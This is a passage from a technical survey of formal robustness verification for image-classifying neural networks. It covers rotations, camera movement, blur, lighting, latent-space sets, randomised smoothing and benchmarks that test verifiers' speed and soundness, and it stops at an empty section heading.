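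The search starts with the whole parameter domain as one box and runs the network at its centre. It then cuts the box into thirds along its longest sides and runs the network at the new centres. In each round it divides the boxes that look most likely to contain a smaller margin, given their size and the margin at their centre. It also keeps dividing the largest boxes, so it eventually explores every region. A graphics processor can process many transformed images at once, so GeoRobust selects more boxes per round than the 1993 algorithm it is based on.

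With n parameters and at most D cuts along each, the search can need up to 3^(nD) runs. Rotation, scaling and two shifts give four parameters, so D = 3 allows 531,441 runs and D = 5 allows about 3.5 billion. In practice the tool can stop much sooner, and the paper reports finding the worst transformation for ResNet50, a large classifier of ordinary photographs, in a few seconds per image on average. Across 18 such classifiers, those with more weights tended to be more robust, and adding layers seemed to help more than widening them.

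The guarantee assumes that the margin can change only at a limited rate as the parameters vary. If so, the search gets as close as desired to the smallest margin after a finite number of runs. But knowing how many runs are enough requires knowing the limit on the rate, and computing that limit exactly for a network is NP-hard. GeoRobust instead estimates it from the slopes between the points it has tried.

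Suppose the margin is 2.0 at one angle and 2.1 at another, 0.1 degrees away. The observed slope is 1 per degree, and if that were the steepest possible slope, the margin could not fall below 2.0 in between. If the network's true limit is 50 per degree, the margin could fall to −0.45, and the observed slope would not be enough to detect this. A counterexample from GeoRobust is real, but a positive lower bound is a proof only if someone has separately established a valid slope limit for that network. DeepG and Super-DeepG avoid this problem because they need a limit only for the pixel values, which they can calculate.

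### Training that makes proofs easier

Training can affect how many images are proved robust as much as the choice of verifier does. Balunovic and colleagues trained the same MNIST network in several ways and tested it on translations of up to two pixels. After ordinary training, the DeepG verifier proved robustness for 12% of images. Training on randomly shifted images raised this to 46.5%, and adding adversarial training, in which the network also learns from pixel changes chosen to cause errors, raised it to 77%. Accuracy stayed between 98.7% and 99.1%.

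Yang and colleagues include the verifier in the training itself, in a method called certified geometric training. At each step they choose a random transformation and a small interval of parameter values around it. FGV computes the worst scores that the interval allows, with the correct class as low as possible and every other class as high as possible. The training then minimises

κ × (error on the transformed image) + (1 − κ) × (error on the worst scores),

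where κ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much weight accuracy receives. Covering the entire range at every step would take too long, so the method relies on the random intervals to cover it over time.

The resulting weights give FGV much tighter bounds. Cohen and colleagues found that, for MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees split into pieces of 0.25 degrees, FGV proved robustness for 94.2% of images on a network with such weights. On the MNIST network from the DeepG study, pieces of that size produced no proofs, and pieces a thousand times smaller produced proofs for only 70% of images.

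The loss in accuracy from certified training varies. On MNIST, the specially trained network classified 99.2% of untransformed images correctly. On CIFAR-10 it reached 80.5%, compared with 74% for DeepG's network with the same architecture. Neither CIFAR-10 network had ordinary training, however, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much accuracy is lost by using certified training instead.

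The picture is worse on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. Cohen and colleagues ran Super-DeepG on Yang's networks and on a network from the 2024 verification competition that had no geometric training:

| Transformation, up to the stated size | Yang's network: accuracy | Yang's network: proved | Competition network: accuracy | Competition network: proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
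| Rotation 5° | 26.0% | 13.0% | 59% | 18% |
| Scaling 2% | 26.1% | 15.9% | 59% | 36% |
| Shear 2% | 27.3% | 19.4% | 59% | 48% |

For rotation, certified training made correct answers easier to prove. Half of them had proofs, compared with 31% on the competition network. But the competition network classified so many more images correctly that it still had more proofs in total. For scaling, the shares of correct answers with proofs were about equal, and for shear, the competition network had both a higher share and more proofs in total. The comparison is rough because its results come from only 100 images and the networks may differ in more than their training.

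## Experiments on viewpoint, blur and learned transformations

Rotation, scaling, shear and translation keep parallel lines parallel, so they cannot reproduce what happens when a camera turns to one side and a square road sign becomes a trapezium, its nearer edge looking longer than its farther one. They also cannot produce blur, uneven light or a change of pose. Verifiers need another way to define the set of images that each of these changes can produce.

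### A camera that turns or moves

A homography is the map between two views of a flat surface. It keeps straight lines straight but need not keep parallel lines parallel. A point at (u0, v0) in one view appears in the other at the horizontal position

u = (H11u0 + H12v0 + H13) / (H31u0 + H32v0 + H33).

The vertical position has a similar formula with the same denominator. The numbers H11 to H33 depend on how the camera has moved. Dividing by the denominator makes distant parts of the surface look smaller. If the denominator is constant, the map is one of the flat-picture operations or a combination of them.

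Durand and colleagues derive these numbers for six camera movements: roll, pitch (tilting up or down), yaw (turning sideways), and shifts forwards, sideways or vertically. They assume that nothing blocks the view, that the lens distortion is known and that the scene is flat, though it need not be flat when the camera only rotates.

Unlike a translation, a camera yaw shifts different parts of the picture by different distances. If the focal length is 100 pixels, a point seen at an angle a from the camera's axis appears 100 tan a pixels from the centre of the picture. After a yaw of five degrees to the right, the centre pixel shows what used to be 8.7 pixels to its right. This distance is 11.4 pixels for a pixel 50 places right of the centre and 10.5 pixels for one 50 places left of it.

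Durand and colleagues bound each pixel by extending the method of Batten and colleagues, which needs a limit on how fast the pixel's value changes. No such limit exists where the denominator reaches zero, but for yaw this only happens at angles of 72 degrees or more, far outside the tested range. They also made the method faster, cutting the time to compute bounds for an MNIST digit from 87.6 seconds to 7.0 for flat rotations of up to five degrees. Those bounds were less than 1% tighter, although the gain reached 7% for rotations of up to 20 degrees on CIFAR-10.

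They passed the bounds to the verifier Venus for 100 images from each of three data sets, including GTSRB, a collection of German traffic sign images. Each test varied one movement and so had a single parameter. The table gives the percentage of images proved robust.

| Movement | Range | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch | 0 to 5° | 5 | 10 | 0 |
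| Yaw | 0 to 5° | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forwards | 0 to 1 m | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Vertical | 0 to 1 m | 53 | 24 | 0 |

On average, Venus took 8 seconds on MNIST, 41 on CIFAR-10 and 5,324 on GTSRB. For CIFAR-10, computing the bounds took 1,859 seconds, much longer than checking the network.

Venus timed out 178 times on GTSRB, out of 600 runs if each movement was tested on all 100 images, so the zeros for GTSRB do not mean that the network failed on every sign. Even a run that finishes without a proof is weak evidence of a failure, because the pixel bounds also include images that no camera movement can produce.

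Loose bounds probably also explain part of the drop at larger angles. For yaw on MNIST, the share of proofs falls from 76% at one degree to 57% at three, 25% at five and 0% at ten. Durand and colleagues mention that the usual remedy is to split the range, but they did not do so for these figures.

Durand and colleagues suggest that roll and sideways shifts did best because they amount to a two-dimensional rotation and a shear, which often appear in training data. But by their formulas, a vertical shift is also a two-dimensional operation, a stretch along one axis, and on CIFAR-10 it did hardly better than moving forwards. Being two-dimensional therefore does not explain the pattern on its own.

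Two features of the set-up limit how far the proofs apply to a real camera. MNIST digits have no associated camera height, and the formulas contain only the ratio of the camera's shift to its height above the surface, so a shift of "one metre" has no fixed meaning. Turning a camera also brings new scenery into the edge of the picture, which the software has to invent. For yaw of up to 2.5 degrees on CIFAR-10, Venus proved 34% of images robust when the gap was filled with black and 42% when it was filled with a mirror image of the existing content, but neither figure covers the scenery a real camera would have captured.

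The most realistic test used a network that helps pilots by detecting whether a runway is visible. For 16% of test images, Venus proved that the network's answer stays the same when the camera shifts by up to 10 centimetres. For rotations of up to one degree, it proved this for 1% of images. The network had not been trained for robustness.

### Several moving objects in one view

In *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) let each object in the picture move separately, whereas a homography moves everything together. They study networks that take a picture of a simulated machine and output an action, such as pushing a cart to keep a pole upright.

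Each object has its own image, its own transformation and a mask, which gives the object's share of each pixel. With a single object, a pixel of the finished picture equals

mask × object + (1 − mask) × background.

Acrobot is a simulated machine with two linked arms. Changing the first arm's angle rotates that arm and shifts the second, which hangs from its end. The second arm also rotates separately, so the picture depends on two angles.

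The mask and the object's colour both change with the angles, so the formula multiplies two varying quantities. Estornell and colleagues compute DeepG's lines for each mask and each object, then use linear bound propagation for the products, the controller and the machine's equations of motion. This gives a box containing every position and speed the machine can have one step later. They then use that box as the starting set for the next step.

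This property differs from transformational robustness, because a good controller has to change its action when the pole tilts. The proof instead establishes bounds on where the machine can go.

Bounding the Acrobot picture took 2.3 seconds at 10 × 10 pixels and 26.2 seconds at 100 × 100, about eleven times as long for a hundred times as many pixels. The boxes grew looser with every step, most of all for Acrobot's second arm. Nobody can compute the exact set of reachable states, so Estornell and colleagues judged the looseness by comparing the boxes with simulated runs. The method requires known equations of motion and a picture that divides into known objects, which are available in a simulator but not for a street scene.

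### Blur and sharpening

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood, using a grid of weights called a kernel. A 3 × 3 box blur gives all nine pixels a weight of 1/9. The identity kernel gives the centre pixel a weight of 1 and the others 0, which leaves the image unchanged.

Brückner and Lomuscio (2025), in *Verification of Neural Networks Against Convolutional Perturbations via Parameterised Kernels*, move gradually from the identity kernel to a chosen filter. Their one parameter, z, is the strength: 0 gives the original picture and 1 the full filter. For motion blur along a diagonal, the full 3 × 3 filter gives a weight of 1/3 to the centre and to its two neighbours on that diagonal. At strength z, the centre's weight is 1 − 2z/3 and each neighbour's is z/3. If the pixel has the value 0.9 and the neighbours have 0.3 and 0, the new value is

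(1 − 2z/3) × 0.9 + (z/3) × 0.3 + (z/3) × 0 = 0.9 − 0.5z.

A kernel of the form Az + B, where A and B are fixed grids, turns an image I into (I ∗ A)z + I ∗ B, where ∗ means applying a kernel to the image. Every pixel is therefore linear in z. The verifier computes I ∗ A and I ∗ B once and places them in front of the network as a linear layer with the single input z. This encoding is exact, so it doesn't need the pixel bounds that rotation requires, and every counterexample is an image that the filter can produce.

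Brückner and Lomuscio ran Venus on 45 problems about fully connected MNIST networks and 50 about ResNet18, a CIFAR-10 network with 11.7 million weights. Venus split the range of z and had 30 minutes per problem. These are the numbers of problems it proved when the strength could take any value from 0 to 1:

| Filter | MNIST, 3 × 3 | MNIST, 9 × 9 | ResNet18, 3 × 3 | ResNet18, 9 × 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
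| Box blur | 44 | 9 | 32 | 10 |
| Sharpening | 45 | 43 | 46 | 40 |
| Motion blur, 0° | 44 | 26 | 42 | 19 |
| Motion blur, 45° | 44 | 16 | 40 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 90° | 44 | 36 | 42 | 17 |
| Motion blur, 135° | 42 | 13 | 35 | 21 |

All the other problems ended with a counterexample. The two sets of tests covered four kernel sizes, five strength ranges and six filters in 11,400 runs, and none timed out. The 3 × 3 box blur took about 1.8 seconds per problem on MNIST and three minutes on ResNet18. Brückner and Lomuscio found that filter size and strength affected the outcome much more than network size did. These counts never rise as the range widens, unlike the 2018 counts for scaling.

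The proofs cover only kernels on the straight path between the identity and one chosen filter. If that filter is a 9 × 9 blur, the path includes the same blur at half strength but not a 5 × 5 blur. Checking only full-strength blurs of different sizes hardly requires a verifier, because, as *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* points out, kernel sizes are whole numbers limited by the size of the picture. A 28 × 28 digit allows 27 sizes from 2 × 2 upwards, so it is enough to run the network on the 27 blurred pictures.

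A method published by Mziou-Sallami and Adjed in 2022 is meant to cover every kernel of a given size with weights between 0 and 1. It lets each pixel take any value between the smallest and largest in its neighbourhood. Brückner and Lomuscio reimplemented the method and could not prove robustness for any problem in four benchmarks, even with 3 × 3 kernels. Almost every run ended with a counterexample. But the method treats the pixels as independent, so one pixel may take its neighbourhood's minimum while the next takes its maximum. The resulting image may not correspond to any single kernel, so these counterexamples do not show that the networks fail on blurred images.

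*Verifying Neural Network Robustness with Dual Perturbations* (Duong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) combines filters with independent noise on each pixel. Across different angles of motion blur, the verifier proved between 156 and 185 problems with the fixed filter alone and between 53 and 126 with the noise added. Some drop was inevitable, because the noise enlarges the set of possible inputs and a larger set contains more counterexamples. The noise also gives every pixel its own parameter, which removes the advantage of having a single parameter z.

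### Uneven light and warped recordings

A bias field is a smooth variation in brightness across a picture, such as a shadow that deepens towards one corner. It multiplies each pixel by a factor that depends on the pixel's position. If the factor at position (x, y) is a + bx + cy, a pixel of value p becomes ap + bpx + cpy. Since p, x and y are constants for a given pixel, the new value is linear in the parameters a, b and c. Adding terms in x², xy and y² allows more complicated shadows with six parameters, still far fewer than in a norm ball.

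Henriksen and colleagues introduced verification against bias fields for large image classifiers in 2021. According to Brückner and Lomuscio, the method places suitable layers in front of the network, as brightness and contrast checks do. The proof covers only shadows that the chosen formula can describe, so a proof that uses a low-degree polynomial does not cover the sharp edge of a tree's shadow on a road sign.

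Duong, Le and colleagues extend this approach to sound and medical recordings in *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2026). Their tool, VeriS, handles filters that act the same way throughout a recording, such as an echo, and changes that vary with position, such as time-warping, which speeds up some parts and slows down others. One parameter z between 0 and 1 again sets the strength of the transformation.

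Their example of time-warping uses a recording with four values, 1, 2, 3 and 4. At full strength, the warp reads the four positions at offsets of 0.2, −1.3, 0.4 and −1.2. The second position therefore takes its value from position 0.7, between the silence before the recording and its first value, which gives 0.7. The warped recording is 1.2, 0.7, 3.4 and 2.8.

To read a value between two positions, the warp weights each recorded value by max(0, 1 − |k|), where k is its distance from the point being read. Many verifiers handle the absolute value badly, so VeriS replaces |k| with ReLU(k) + ReLU(−k). The warp then becomes a small ReLU network in front of the original one. This adds neurons that may be unstable, whereas the blur layer adds no such neurons.

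With VeriS, existing verifiers solved 4,289 of 5,508 problems within 60 seconds each. *Verifying Structural Robustness of Deep Neural Network* states in its abstract that the tool "successfully verifies 78%" of the specifications, but the main text calls these problems solved, so the figure may include counterexamples. The paper acknowledges that all the filter weights, or all the offsets, have to grow in proportion to z. Giving each weight its own parameter would cover more filters, but the weights might then no longer add up to 1, and the verifier could return counterexamples that no real filter produces.

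### Transformations learned from examples

No short formula describes how a face changes when the head turns, or how a scene changes when an object partly covers it. A generative model can learn such changes from examples. Its encoder compresses an image into a list of numbers, called a latent code, and its decoder turns a code back into an image. If training succeeds, a small change to the code produces a plausible change in the image, and the verifier then checks a set of codes.

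Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023), in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, use three kinds of set:

- A segment joins the codes of two images, such as two views of the same object.
- An axis varies one number that training has tied to a particular change, such as shear or a beard.
- A region lets every number in the code vary by up to ε.

The most direct way to verify such a set is to place the decoder in front of the classifier and check the combined network, as Mirman and colleagues did in 2021. But a decoder that generates sharp images is a large network, which the verifier must also analyze. The proof also covers only the decoder's images, not photographs. If the decoder never generates glasses, the verifier can "prove" that glasses do not affect the classifier without checking any image that contains them.

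Hanspal and Lomuscio avoid running the decoder during verification. They divide the classifier into early layers F, which compute features of the image, and late layers T, which use those features to assign a class. They attach a small invertible network E after F, so the latent code of an image x is E(F(x)). Because E is invertible, the verifier can turn a set of codes back into a set of features and check that T assigns them all the same class. They use the decoder only to draw counterexamples for people to look at.

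They compared the two approaches on a network that classifies faces as male or female, using 100 segments that change the direction a head faces. The times are averages over successful proofs.

| Image size | Method | Activations to check | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | Deep decoder in front | 27,000 | 64 | 29 | 7 | 22.3 s |
| 64 × 64 | ResNet18 decoder in front | 200,000 | 0 | 42 | 58 | – |
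| 64 × 64 | Invertible network, 392 numbers | 1,300 | 91 | 9 | 0 | 2.7 s |
| 128 × 128 | Deep decoder in front | 100,000 | 66 | 22 | 12 | 35.3 s |
| 128 × 128 | Invertible network, 392 numbers | 648 | 96 | 4 | 0 | 1.9 s |

The verifier finishes sooner largely because it has far less of the network to search. The higher share of proofs does not mean the classifier became more robust, because one approach proves properties of images generated by a decoder and the other proves properties of features.

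The number of parameters matters here too. A segment should have one parameter, the position along the line. But Hanspal and Lomuscio's printed formula lets each number in the code move separately between its two end values, which describes a box with as many parameters as the code has numbers. For regions, where all the numbers vary by the same amount around one image, they could prove fewer than 10% of cases, and only up to ε = 0.01.

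### Whether the proof covers real images

The main objection to these proofs is that a set of codes may not match the change it is supposed to represent. The set can omit real views of a turning head and include images that show something else. Estornell and colleagues similarly point out that, for controllers, the computed set may not contain everything the camera could capture, because a trained model generates the images.

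Hanspal and Lomuscio accept that they have not solved this problem and recommend their method for changes that are hard to define mathematically. The method does remove the dependence on the decoder's images. If a photograph's code lies in the verified set, which anyone can check by running F and E on the photograph, the proof applies to the photograph itself, even if the decoder would reconstruct it badly. A view whose code lies outside the set has no guarantee.

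To estimate how often that happens, they took images of objects at intermediate poses and measured how far the images' codes lay from the line between the codes of the two extreme poses. For most queries, the distances were small compared with those for an untrained set of codes. That supports using the line as an approximation, but a set that contains only the line still excludes codes slightly off it.

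Another worry is circularity, because the classifier's own early layers help to define the set. Hanspal and Lomuscio reply that F and E together are simply an encoder, like the one in any other method of this kind. This answers the objection, but if the early layers produce unusual outputs for a certain pose, its code may still land far from the line. The proof will then omit the pose on which the classifier is most likely to fail.

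When the decoder turned the verifier's counterexamples into images, only 34% of the faces still changed the classifier's decision, compared with 85% of the traffic signs and 70% of the clothing. A short search around each code raised these shares to 100% for faces, 92% for traffic signs and 96% for clothing. The codes the verifier returns are therefore usually close to real failures, even when they do not produce one themselves.

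### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee without searching the network, but the guarantee applies to a smoothed classifier instead of the original network. The smoothed classifier runs the original network on many randomly changed copies of an image and returns the most frequent label.

For brightness, the random change can be an offset drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1. Suppose the network returns "3" for 97.7% of these offsets. In the worst case, the offsets that give another label all lie at one end of the distribution, more than two standard deviations from the mean. Changing the image's brightness by less than 0.2 can move the mean towards them, but more than half of the offsets still give "3". The smoothed classifier's label therefore stays "3" for every brightness change smaller than 0.2 in either direction, whatever the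 network's internal structure.

The true percentage is unknown, so the method estimates it from samples. If 1,000 random offsets all give "3", the true percentage is at least 99.3% with 99.9% confidence, and the guaranteed range is about 0.246. Estornell and colleagues note that more computing time increases confidence in methods of this type, but no number of samples brings it to 100%.

An exact proof for the original network has no such chance of error. The two methods can also give different results for the same image. The original network might fail at an offset of exactly 0.1, which an exact verifier would report as a counterexample, while the smoothed classifier keeps its label because the network's other predictions outvote that failure. To benefit from the smoothed classifier's guarantee, the user has to deploy that classifier and run the network many times for every image.

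The brightness argument relies on two offsets adding up to a third. Rotation with interpolation does not combine this way, because rotating an image by two degrees and then by three blurs it twice, so the result differs slightly from a single five-degree rotation. Smoothing over rotations therefore needs an extra bound on this difference. For camera movement, Durand and colleagues cite smoothing methods by Hu and colleagues that require a point cloud, a three-dimensional record of the scene, whereas a homography requires only that the scene be flat.

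## Tests with planted counterexamples or controlled difficulty

Timing experiments such as the Venus2 tests compare networks that differ in several ways at once, so they cannot show which difference made the search longer.

The correct answers are often unknown, so if one verifier reports a proof and no other tool finds a counterexample, there is nothing to check the claim against. In 2023, the α,β-CROWN team contributed a set of vision transformers, a newer type of image network, to the annual competition. The Marabou team claimed a proof for every problem in the set, and no participant found a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) reports that Marabou's proofs later turned out to be unsound because of issues with an external solver.

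### Splitting one neuron into two

Li and Nguyen (2025), in *Destabilizing Neurons to Generate Challenging Neural Network Verification Benchmarks*, start with problems that verifiers can already solve and rewrite each network to have more unstable neurons. Their tool, ReluSplitter, leaves the network's outputs and the property unchanged, so the correct answer stays the same.

In their example, a neuron outputs ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), where x1 lies between 1 and 4 and x2 between 1 and 2. Its sum lies between 3 and 7, so the neuron is always on and a verifier never has to split it. ReluSplitter picks a number inside that range, here 4.5, and replaces the neuron with two others:

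- a = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 3.5)
- b = ReLU(3.5 − x1 − x2)

A third neuron, in an extra layer, outputs ReLU(a − b + 4.5). If both inputs are 1, then a = 0, b = 1.5 and the output is 3, as before. If x1 = 4 and x2 = 2, then a = 2.5, b = 0 and the output is 7. The difference a − b always equals x1 + x2 − 3.5, so the output is the same as before for every input.

The sum for a ranges from −1.5 to 2.5 and the sum for b from −2.5 to 1.5, so both new neurons are unstable. The example network now has four unstable neurons instead of two, and 16 possible activation patterns instead of 4. But a and b are never on together, and they are both off only where their sums are exactly zero. A verifier that uses this dependency therefore must consider 8 patterns, still twice the original 4.

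### Slowdowns and lost results

Li and Nguyen began with 350 problems, taken from earlier competitions, that verifiers could solve within one or two minutes, and allowed three times as long for each rewritten version. They also made a control version of each network by replacing each of the same neurons with two scaled copies that add up to the original. The control has the same size and layout as the rewritten network but no additional unstable neurons.

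The table gives the running time as a multiple of the time for the original problem. Oval21 and SRI ResNet consist of convolutional networks for CIFAR-10.

| Benchmark | Verifier | Control: mean | Rewritten: mean | Rewritten: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | α,β-CROWN | 0.93 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| ACAS Xu | Marabou | 1.25 | 2.84 | 1.42 |
| ACAS Xu | NeuralSAT | 1.13 | 1.85 | 1.19 |
| ACAS Xu | nnenum | 1.10 | 1.41 | 1.15 |
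| MNIST | α,β-CROWN | 1.07 | 12.61 | 1.10 |
| MNIST | Marabou | 0.77 | 6.59 | 1.72 |
| MNIST | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 6.39 | 1.29 |
| MNIST | nnenum | 1.58 | 7.49 | 4.73 |
| Oval21 | α,β-CROWN | 1.12 | 2.99 | 1.87 |
| Oval21 | NeuralSAT | 1.11 | 9.83 | 2.63 |
| SRI ResNet | α,β-CROWN | 4.05 | 7.23 | 1.06 |
| SRI ResNet | NeuralSAT | 1.07 | 4.94 | 1.88 |

Some problems also went from solved to unsolved. NeuralSAT still solved all 41 rewritten MNIST problems, while nnenum timed out on 1, α,β-CROWN on 3 and Marabou on 13. On the convolutional networks, 55 rewritten problems timed out for α,β-CROWN or NeuralSAT. When Li and Nguyen reran these with a 20-minute limit, only 7 finished.

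This is the most direct test of the claim that the size of the search determines whether a verifier finishes. Each comparison keeps the function, the property and the answer the same, and the control shows how much of the slowdown comes from the larger network, which is very little in most rows. The exception is α,β-CROWN on SRI ResNet, where the control alone took four times as long on average and sometimes timed out. A large part of that slowdown therefore has a cause other than the size of the search.

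The effect is also much smaller than the worst case, in which the work would double with every neuron that ReluSplitter splits. The median slowdown was less than fivefold for every verifier, and usually less than twofold. Li and Nguyen found that problems that were harder before splitting slowed down more, and attribute the small effect on easy problems to fixed overhead, such as loading software, which takes up most of a short run.

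ACAS Xu changed least, perhaps because verifiers can split on its five inputs, which stabilises the added neurons along with the others. If so, ReluSplitter should also have little effect on a rotation or brightness check with one or two parameters. According to Ladner and colleagues, the competition's version of the benchmark includes bias-field problems on CIFAR-10, which could be used to test this prediction for at least one kind of transformation.

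Besides adding cases, the rewriting loosens the relaxation. At x1 + x2 = 3.5, the original neuron outputs exactly 4.5, but after the split the triangle relaxation allows anything between about 3.56 and 5.44. The tool also scales the two new neurons by random factors, which Li and Nguyen acknowledge can make some kinds of bound less accurate. They report running times but not the number of subproblems, so the experiment does not separate the time added by extra cases from the time added by looser bounds. Looser bounds slow a branch-and-bound verifier mainly by forcing more splits, so both effects are consistent with the claim about search size.

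### Networks that are robust by construction

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) object that ReluSplitter varies only one source of difficulty and takes its answers from existing benchmarks. They instead construct networks whose robustness follows from a short mathematical argument, with settings that make it harder for a verifier to prove.

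One of their constructions uses pairs of neurons that receive the same sum s and add different constants, b and c, to it. If b > c, then ReLU(s + b) − ReLU(s + c) is never negative. The correct class's score is a constant Γ plus the average of these differences, and every other class scores 0, so the correct class leads by at least Γ. But a relaxation that treats the two neurons separately allows the difference to be negative. In the one-pixel network, for example, the triangle relaxation let h1 − h2 fall to −0.4.

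A simplified version shows how Γ controls the search. Take twenty copies of that pair, each with its own input between −1 and 1. The relaxation error is 0.4 for each pair, so the lower bound on the margin is Γ − 0.4 before any splits. One split resolves a pair and raises the bound by 0.02. If Γ = 0.3, the verifier needs 6 splits along every branch, or 64 cases. If Γ = 0.1, it needs 16 splits, or 65,536 cases, although the two networks differ in only one constant. A verifier that used the fact that the second neuron in each pair never exceeds the first would need no splits.

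Another construction makes the network large while keeping the search small. If an input x always lies between α and β, then for any constant t, the expression t + ReLU(α − x) + ReLU(x − β) equals t throughout the domain. Replacing every input with such an expression maps the whole domain to a single point, and the layers that follow can have any depth and width. Even interval arithmetic shows that every later neuron is stable, so if a verifier is slow on such a network, it is probably because of the time needed to process a large network.

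Troxell and colleagues tested five verifiers on their networks and found several problems with numerical tolerances and one programming error. One of their methods uses an MILP solver to find the exact radius at which a network stops being robust, then sets the test radius slightly below it. The known answer therefore depends on the solver's accuracy, especially when the two radii are very close.

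### Logical formulas with known answers

The SAT ReLU benchmark consists of networks built from random 3-SAT formulas, 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable, using gadgets like those in the NP-hardness proof. A network has a counterexample exactly when its formula is satisfiable. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) describes a similar set of 96 networks. It explains how to generate satisfiable formulas by choosing the truth values first and then adding random clauses that don't contradict them.

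The competition's formulas have between 2 and 100 variables, and between one and five clauses per variable. A network for v variables and c clauses has c + 2v neurons in a single hidden layer. The largest possible network therefore has 700 neurons, fewer than the 1,024 ReLU neurons in the four-layer MNIST network that Venus2 handled.

The networks are very hard to verify for their size because the initial relaxation proves nothing. To force each input x to be 0 or 1, the 2025 paper requires x − ReLU(2x − 1) to equal 0. Because 2x − 1 ranges from −1 to 1, the upper line of the triangle relaxation is x. The relaxation therefore allows ReLU(2x − 1) = x for every x, so the requirement excludes no value between 0 and 1. The relaxation also accepts 0.5 for every input, which is the false solution that the NP-hardness proof had to rule out.

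Splitting on that neuron fixes x at 0 if the neuron is off and at 1 if it is on. A verifier that splits this way tries truth values one variable at a time, with up to 2^100 combinations for the largest formulas. After some splits, the relaxation can discard a case only if every literal in some clause is false, or if clauses with one remaining literal force values that make some clause false. SAT solvers make the same check much faster, without a linear program, and typically solve random formulas with 100 variables in well under a second. A timeout on SAT ReLU therefore shows that the verifier is slow at this kind of logic, but does not show that the formula is hard.

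The tools entered on SAT ReLU in 2025 included α,β-CROWN, PyRAT and nnenum, according to the descriptions that Kaulen and colleagues reproduce. CORA's list of benchmarks omits SAT ReLU. The competition's overall totals combine SAT ReLU with other benchmarks, so they do not show how large a formula each verifier could handle. The number of variables alone would not fully measure size, because a formula with 100 variables can have from 100 to 500 clauses.

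### Counterexamples that attacks miss

If a verifier's initial gradient-based attack finds a counterexample, the verifier doesn't need to attempt a proof, so the test can't reveal errors in its proof method. Zhou, Shen and colleagues therefore trained networks to have counterexamples that such attacks do not find. A verifier that reports a proof of robustness on one of these problems must be wrong.

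The researchers chose random inputs near the edge of the permitted range as the intended counterexamples. They then trained each network toward two conflicting goals: misclassifying the chosen inputs by a small margin, and correctly classifying all the inputs that an attack found during training. To preserve earlier corrections, each training step also used attacks from the previous 300 rounds. Finally, they ran much stronger attacks, with 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and dropped every counterexample these found. This left 206 hidden counterexamples in 26 small networks, whose inputs were lists of 10 numbers or pictures of 5 by 5 pixels.

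In the two networks examined more closely, changing each input value by an average of less than 0.001 was enough to restore the correct label. Each value was allowed to change by up to 0.2 or 0.5 in either direction, so the counterexamples occupied tiny regions.

With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou all claimed false proofs:

| Network type | Hidden counterexamples | α,β-CROWN, splitting neurons | α,β-CROWN, splitting inputs | NeuralSAT, splitting neurons | NeuralSAT, splitting inputs | Marabou 2023 |
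|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average pooling | 20 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 4 | 0 |
| Tanh activation | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Vision transformer | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 19 |

Average pooling replaces a block of values with its average. The block's size and the distance it moves between positions are separate settings, but the library auto_LiRPA treated them as equal and therefore computed bounds for a different network. Both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT use this library, so comparing their answers would not have revealed every error. The library's developers have since fixed this mistake. Marabou's developers suspected a problem in how their tool interacts with Gurobi, but did not find the specific cause.

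PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou claimed no false proofs, though neither could run on the vision transformers. No verifier claimed a false proof on the standard ReLU networks, which contained 137 of the hidden counterexamples. But most of those runs ended with no answer, and PyRAT, for example, found no counterexamples in the whole benchmark. This weakens the result as evidence of soundness, because a verifier that times out before completing a proof cannot make a false claim.

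### When the deployed network differs from the verified one

A correct proof about a network may not hold for the program that runs it, because computers round numbers. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, because the next number the format can store is 100,000,008. Adding 100,000,000, 1 and −100,000,000 in that order therefore gives 0, while adding the two large numbers first gives 1. Different processors and software libraries may add a neuron's inputs in different orders.

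A malicious designer could use this sum as a switch. The sum always equals 1 in exact arithmetic, so a verifier that assumes exact arithmetic would check only the network's normal behaviour. On a machine that computes the sum as 0, the network could add a large amount to the wrong class's score.

Szász and colleagues built networks that detect the order or precision of the arithmetic, and used them to mislead every verifier they tested. Some of those verifiers account for rounding in their own calculations, so their bounds are valid for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues show that these bounds may not hold for the deployed network, because it also rounds and its results may vary from run to run. They argue that covering every result the deployed network can produce requires significantly more computation.

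The problem also affects networks that were not designed to deceive. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) describes how to construct images that exploit the difference between exact and rounded arithmetic in verified networks. A branch-and-bound verifier discards a case as soon as the lower bound on its margin is positive, even if the bound is only 0.000001, and rounding can easily change the margin by that much. Requiring a larger margin would help if the rounding error has a proven upper limit. The paper suggests either modelling the rounding in both the verifier and the deployed program, or using quantised networks, which avoid floating-point numbers.

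Rounding also complicates checking counterexamples. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the constraints slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for refuting it. In 2026, the organisers required the input to lie exactly within the permitted set and ran the network in one fixed software environment. If the output missed the conditions for a counterexample by no more than 0.0001, the tool still received its points, but the organisers did not penalise other tools for claiming a proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline verdicts could still change in a different environment.

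### Proofs that another program can check

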